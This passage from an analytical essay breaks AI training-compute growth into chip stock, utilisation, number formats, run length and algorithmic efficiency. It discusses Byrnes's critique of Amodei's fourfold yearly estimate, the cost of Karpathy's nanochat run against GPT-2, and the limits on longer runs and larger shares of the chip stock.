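The low stock rate is Epoch AI's result from yearly data, and the high rate is the top of that result's 90% interval. The range for algorithmic efficiency comes from Epoch AI's analysis of how long training runs can get. Multiplying the middle case by 1.6 a year for chip speed would count that gain twice and raise the total to 1.8 million times.

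Nearly all the uncertainty comes from software. Over six years, the stock factor ranges from 86 to 244, while the efficiency factor ranges from 64 to 47,000. The stock series ends in 2024, but the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, which brings growth since the end of 2019 to about 220 times, near the high figure. Even the low efficiency factor of 64 may be too high. Small-scale experiments on public models and data found a 15-fold gain, which would reduce the low estimate for stock and efficiency combined to about 1,300 times.

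The two factors aren't independent either, since some software gains grow with compute.

### Three borderline cases

If a new chip supports 4-bit arithmetic and developers then find a way to use it without making the model much worse, the speedup belongs in speed per chip, because the chip runs faster in the format developers now use. It should count from when developers adopt the format, which may be well after the chip's release. Any loss in the model's quality counts against algorithmic efficiency.

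Engineers who restore lost utilisation raise the utilisation term. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes imagines a company whose utilisation falls from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips, because of new problems with the connections between them, and returns to 60% after clever programming. Suppose the company went from 10,000 chips to 20,000:

| Stage | Chips | Utilisation | Equivalent in fully used chips |
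|---|---|---|---|
| Before the expansion | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| After the expansion | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| After the repair | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 |

Compute and the number of chips have both doubled. Counting the repair as a separate 1.5-fold software gain would wrongly imply that compute had tripled.

Companies do seem to spend much of this effort keeping utilisation steady. One of Byrnes's readers collected published figures of 30% for a single V100 in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM on about 6,000 TPUs in 2022, and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 on 32,000 H100s in 2025. The highest figure collected was 55%, on 12,000 GPUs in 2024.

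FlashAttention also belongs under utilisation. It is a faster way to compute attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to the others. It processes the data in small blocks that fit in the processor's own memory, so the chip spends less time moving data to and from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The number of operations in the model stays the same, so algorithmic efficiency doesn't change.

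Byrnes reports that FlashAttention made some training setups three times as fast, but a reader objected that this speed-up applies mainly to the attention step. If attention took 30% of the training time, tripling its speed would cut the total by 20%, making training 1.25 times as fast. FlashAttention could raise algorithmic efficiency indirectly if it let developers train on longer texts and this improved the model.

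### Whether Amodei's estimate counts gains twice

Byrnes suspects that Amodei's estimate of a fourfold yearly gain includes many improvements of this kind. Amodei writes that new generations of hardware have the same effect as better methods, and that his team's older figure of 1.68 left out "efficiency and hardware". His fourfold gain may therefore include better chips. If better chips account for a factor of 1.35, software accounts for a factor of about 3. Multiplying the full 4 by growth in the stock of computing power would then count the improvement in chips twice.

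Byrnes mainly argues that hardware-specific improvements are limited. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, and a number can't be stored in less than one bit. Byrnes guesses that programmers might speed up a careless first version 20-fold, and a version they had already worked on for months perhaps threefold. Gains like these can't keep multiplying for seven years. If they make up much of Amodei's total, which Byrnes puts at 3,000-fold or more since about 2018, Amodei must be counting repeated recoveries from the problems that new hardware causes.

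There is also a good case for counting such work as software, because programmers do it. Without them, the company in the example would have had the equivalent of 8,000 fully used chips instead of 12,000. Anyone studying what research achieves, or what AI programmers could add with a fixed supply of chips, should credit them with the difference.

But if the repair counts as a software gain of 1.5, the hardware gain from the larger cluster has to shrink to 1.33 (8,000 / 6,000), so that the two multiply to the correct total of 2. A forecaster double-counts by taking hardware growth from peak speeds, as Epoch AI's stock estimate does, and then also counting the repair as a software gain.

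Byrnes's classification is therefore right for the product in the table of cases. Amodei gave no breakdown of his number, so it is unclear whether he counted anything twice.

### GPT-2's performance for $73

A small public project shows how hard it is to divide a measured gain among these causes. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, describes using a program called nanochat to train a model that beats OpenAI's GPT-2 on a combined score from 22 benchmarks. He compares the rental cost of the two training runs:

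- **GPT-2 (2019):** 32 TPU v3 units × 168 hours × $8 an hour ≈ $43,000
- **nanochat (2026):** one server with eight H100s × 3.04 hours × $24 an hour ≈ $73

The cost fell almost 600-fold in seven years. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy puts this at about 2.5-fold a year.

He credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Byrnes offers a guess: 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning methods, 2.5 for optimisation (such as FlashAttention) and 8 for data. These multiply to 600, but so do many other combinations:

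| Split | Hardware | Optimisation | Learning methods | Data | Algorithmic efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 6 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 1.69 |
| Hardware costs fell faster | 15 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.2 | 1.49 |
| No gain from optimisation | 6 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 1.93 |

The last column combines only learning methods and data, because optimisation counts as utilisation. Byrnes's hardware factor is based on performance per dollar growing 30% a year. The factor of 15 is based on 47%, the top of the range in Epoch AI's analysis of training time.

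The division between learning methods and data is just as uncertain. Byrnes's split implies that learning methods alone improved by a factor of 1.26 a year. Swapping the factors of 5 for learning methods and 8 for data would raise that to 1.35 without changing the total cost. Data clearly matters. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat used selected educational text, which better prepares a model for tests of knowledge and reasoning. In March 2026, a switch to another text collection helped cut nanochat's training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

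All three splits give a rate well below 3. If algorithmic efficiency had tripled every year and performance per dollar had grown 1.35-fold a year, matching GPT-2 would have cost about $2.40 in 2026. These low rates are evidence against a threefold yearly gain for small models. They are weaker evidence about large models, because the nanochat run used fewer than 10²⁰ operations, too few to benefit from techniques that work only at large scale.

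### Why training compute grew faster than the chip stock

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, more than twice as fast as the stock of Nvidia chips. Developers did this by using a larger share of the world's chips for each training run and by making the runs longer.

Pilz and colleagues provide most of the numbers needed to explain the difference. The leading companies' machines grew 2.7-fold a year in 16-bit performance, or 3.0-fold in each chip's fastest format down to 8 bits. The largest training runs also lasted 1.4 times as long each year. Dividing these rates by one another gives a rough breakdown:

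| Source of growth | Yearly factor |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's installed stock, 16-bit | 2.3 |
| Larger share of the stock in companies' leading machines | 1.17 |
| Shorter number formats | 1.11 |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 |
| Product | 4.2 |

The product, 4.2-fold a year, matches a cited estimate for the largest models from 2018 to 2024 (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9). The larger share in the second row is compatible with the fall in the record machine's share since 2019, because the 2019 record holder was a government machine.

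Throughout 2019 to 2025, companies' largest machines also had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs needed. The performance needed for those runs grew 3.4-fold a year, slightly faster than the performance of the machines, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Using 3.4 instead of 3.0 gives 4.8-fold growth in training compute, close to Epoch AI's figure of 5.

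The leading developers are still increasing their share of AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share of all the AI computing power sold to date rose from about 6% to 8.5% in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

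Neither longer runs nor larger shares can continue indefinitely. A developer who starts a long run commits to today's chips and methods, while a rival who starts later can use better ones and may still finish first. Suppose that chips and methods together improve by a factor of g a year. With a fixed budget and finishing date, a run of L years achieves effective compute proportional to:

L × g^(−L)

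This is largest when L = 1/ln g. Performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Neither rate includes the other, so we can multiply them to get g = 4.05, which makes the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gets the same figure and expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If algorithmic efficiency only doubled each year, the best length would be about 12 months. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

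A developer's share of the stock has a harder limit. At the end of 2025, the largest single site had about 3% of the computing power in operation. If training runs there stayed the same length and their compute grew fivefold a year, while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold, the site's share would double every year. After about five years, a run would need every AI chip in the world. In practice, the limit would come sooner because inference and experiments also use chips.

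After that, training compute could grow only as fast as the stock, apart from gains in utilisation and number formats. Epoch AI calculates that to keep up fourfold growth then, companies would have to more than double their investment each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.
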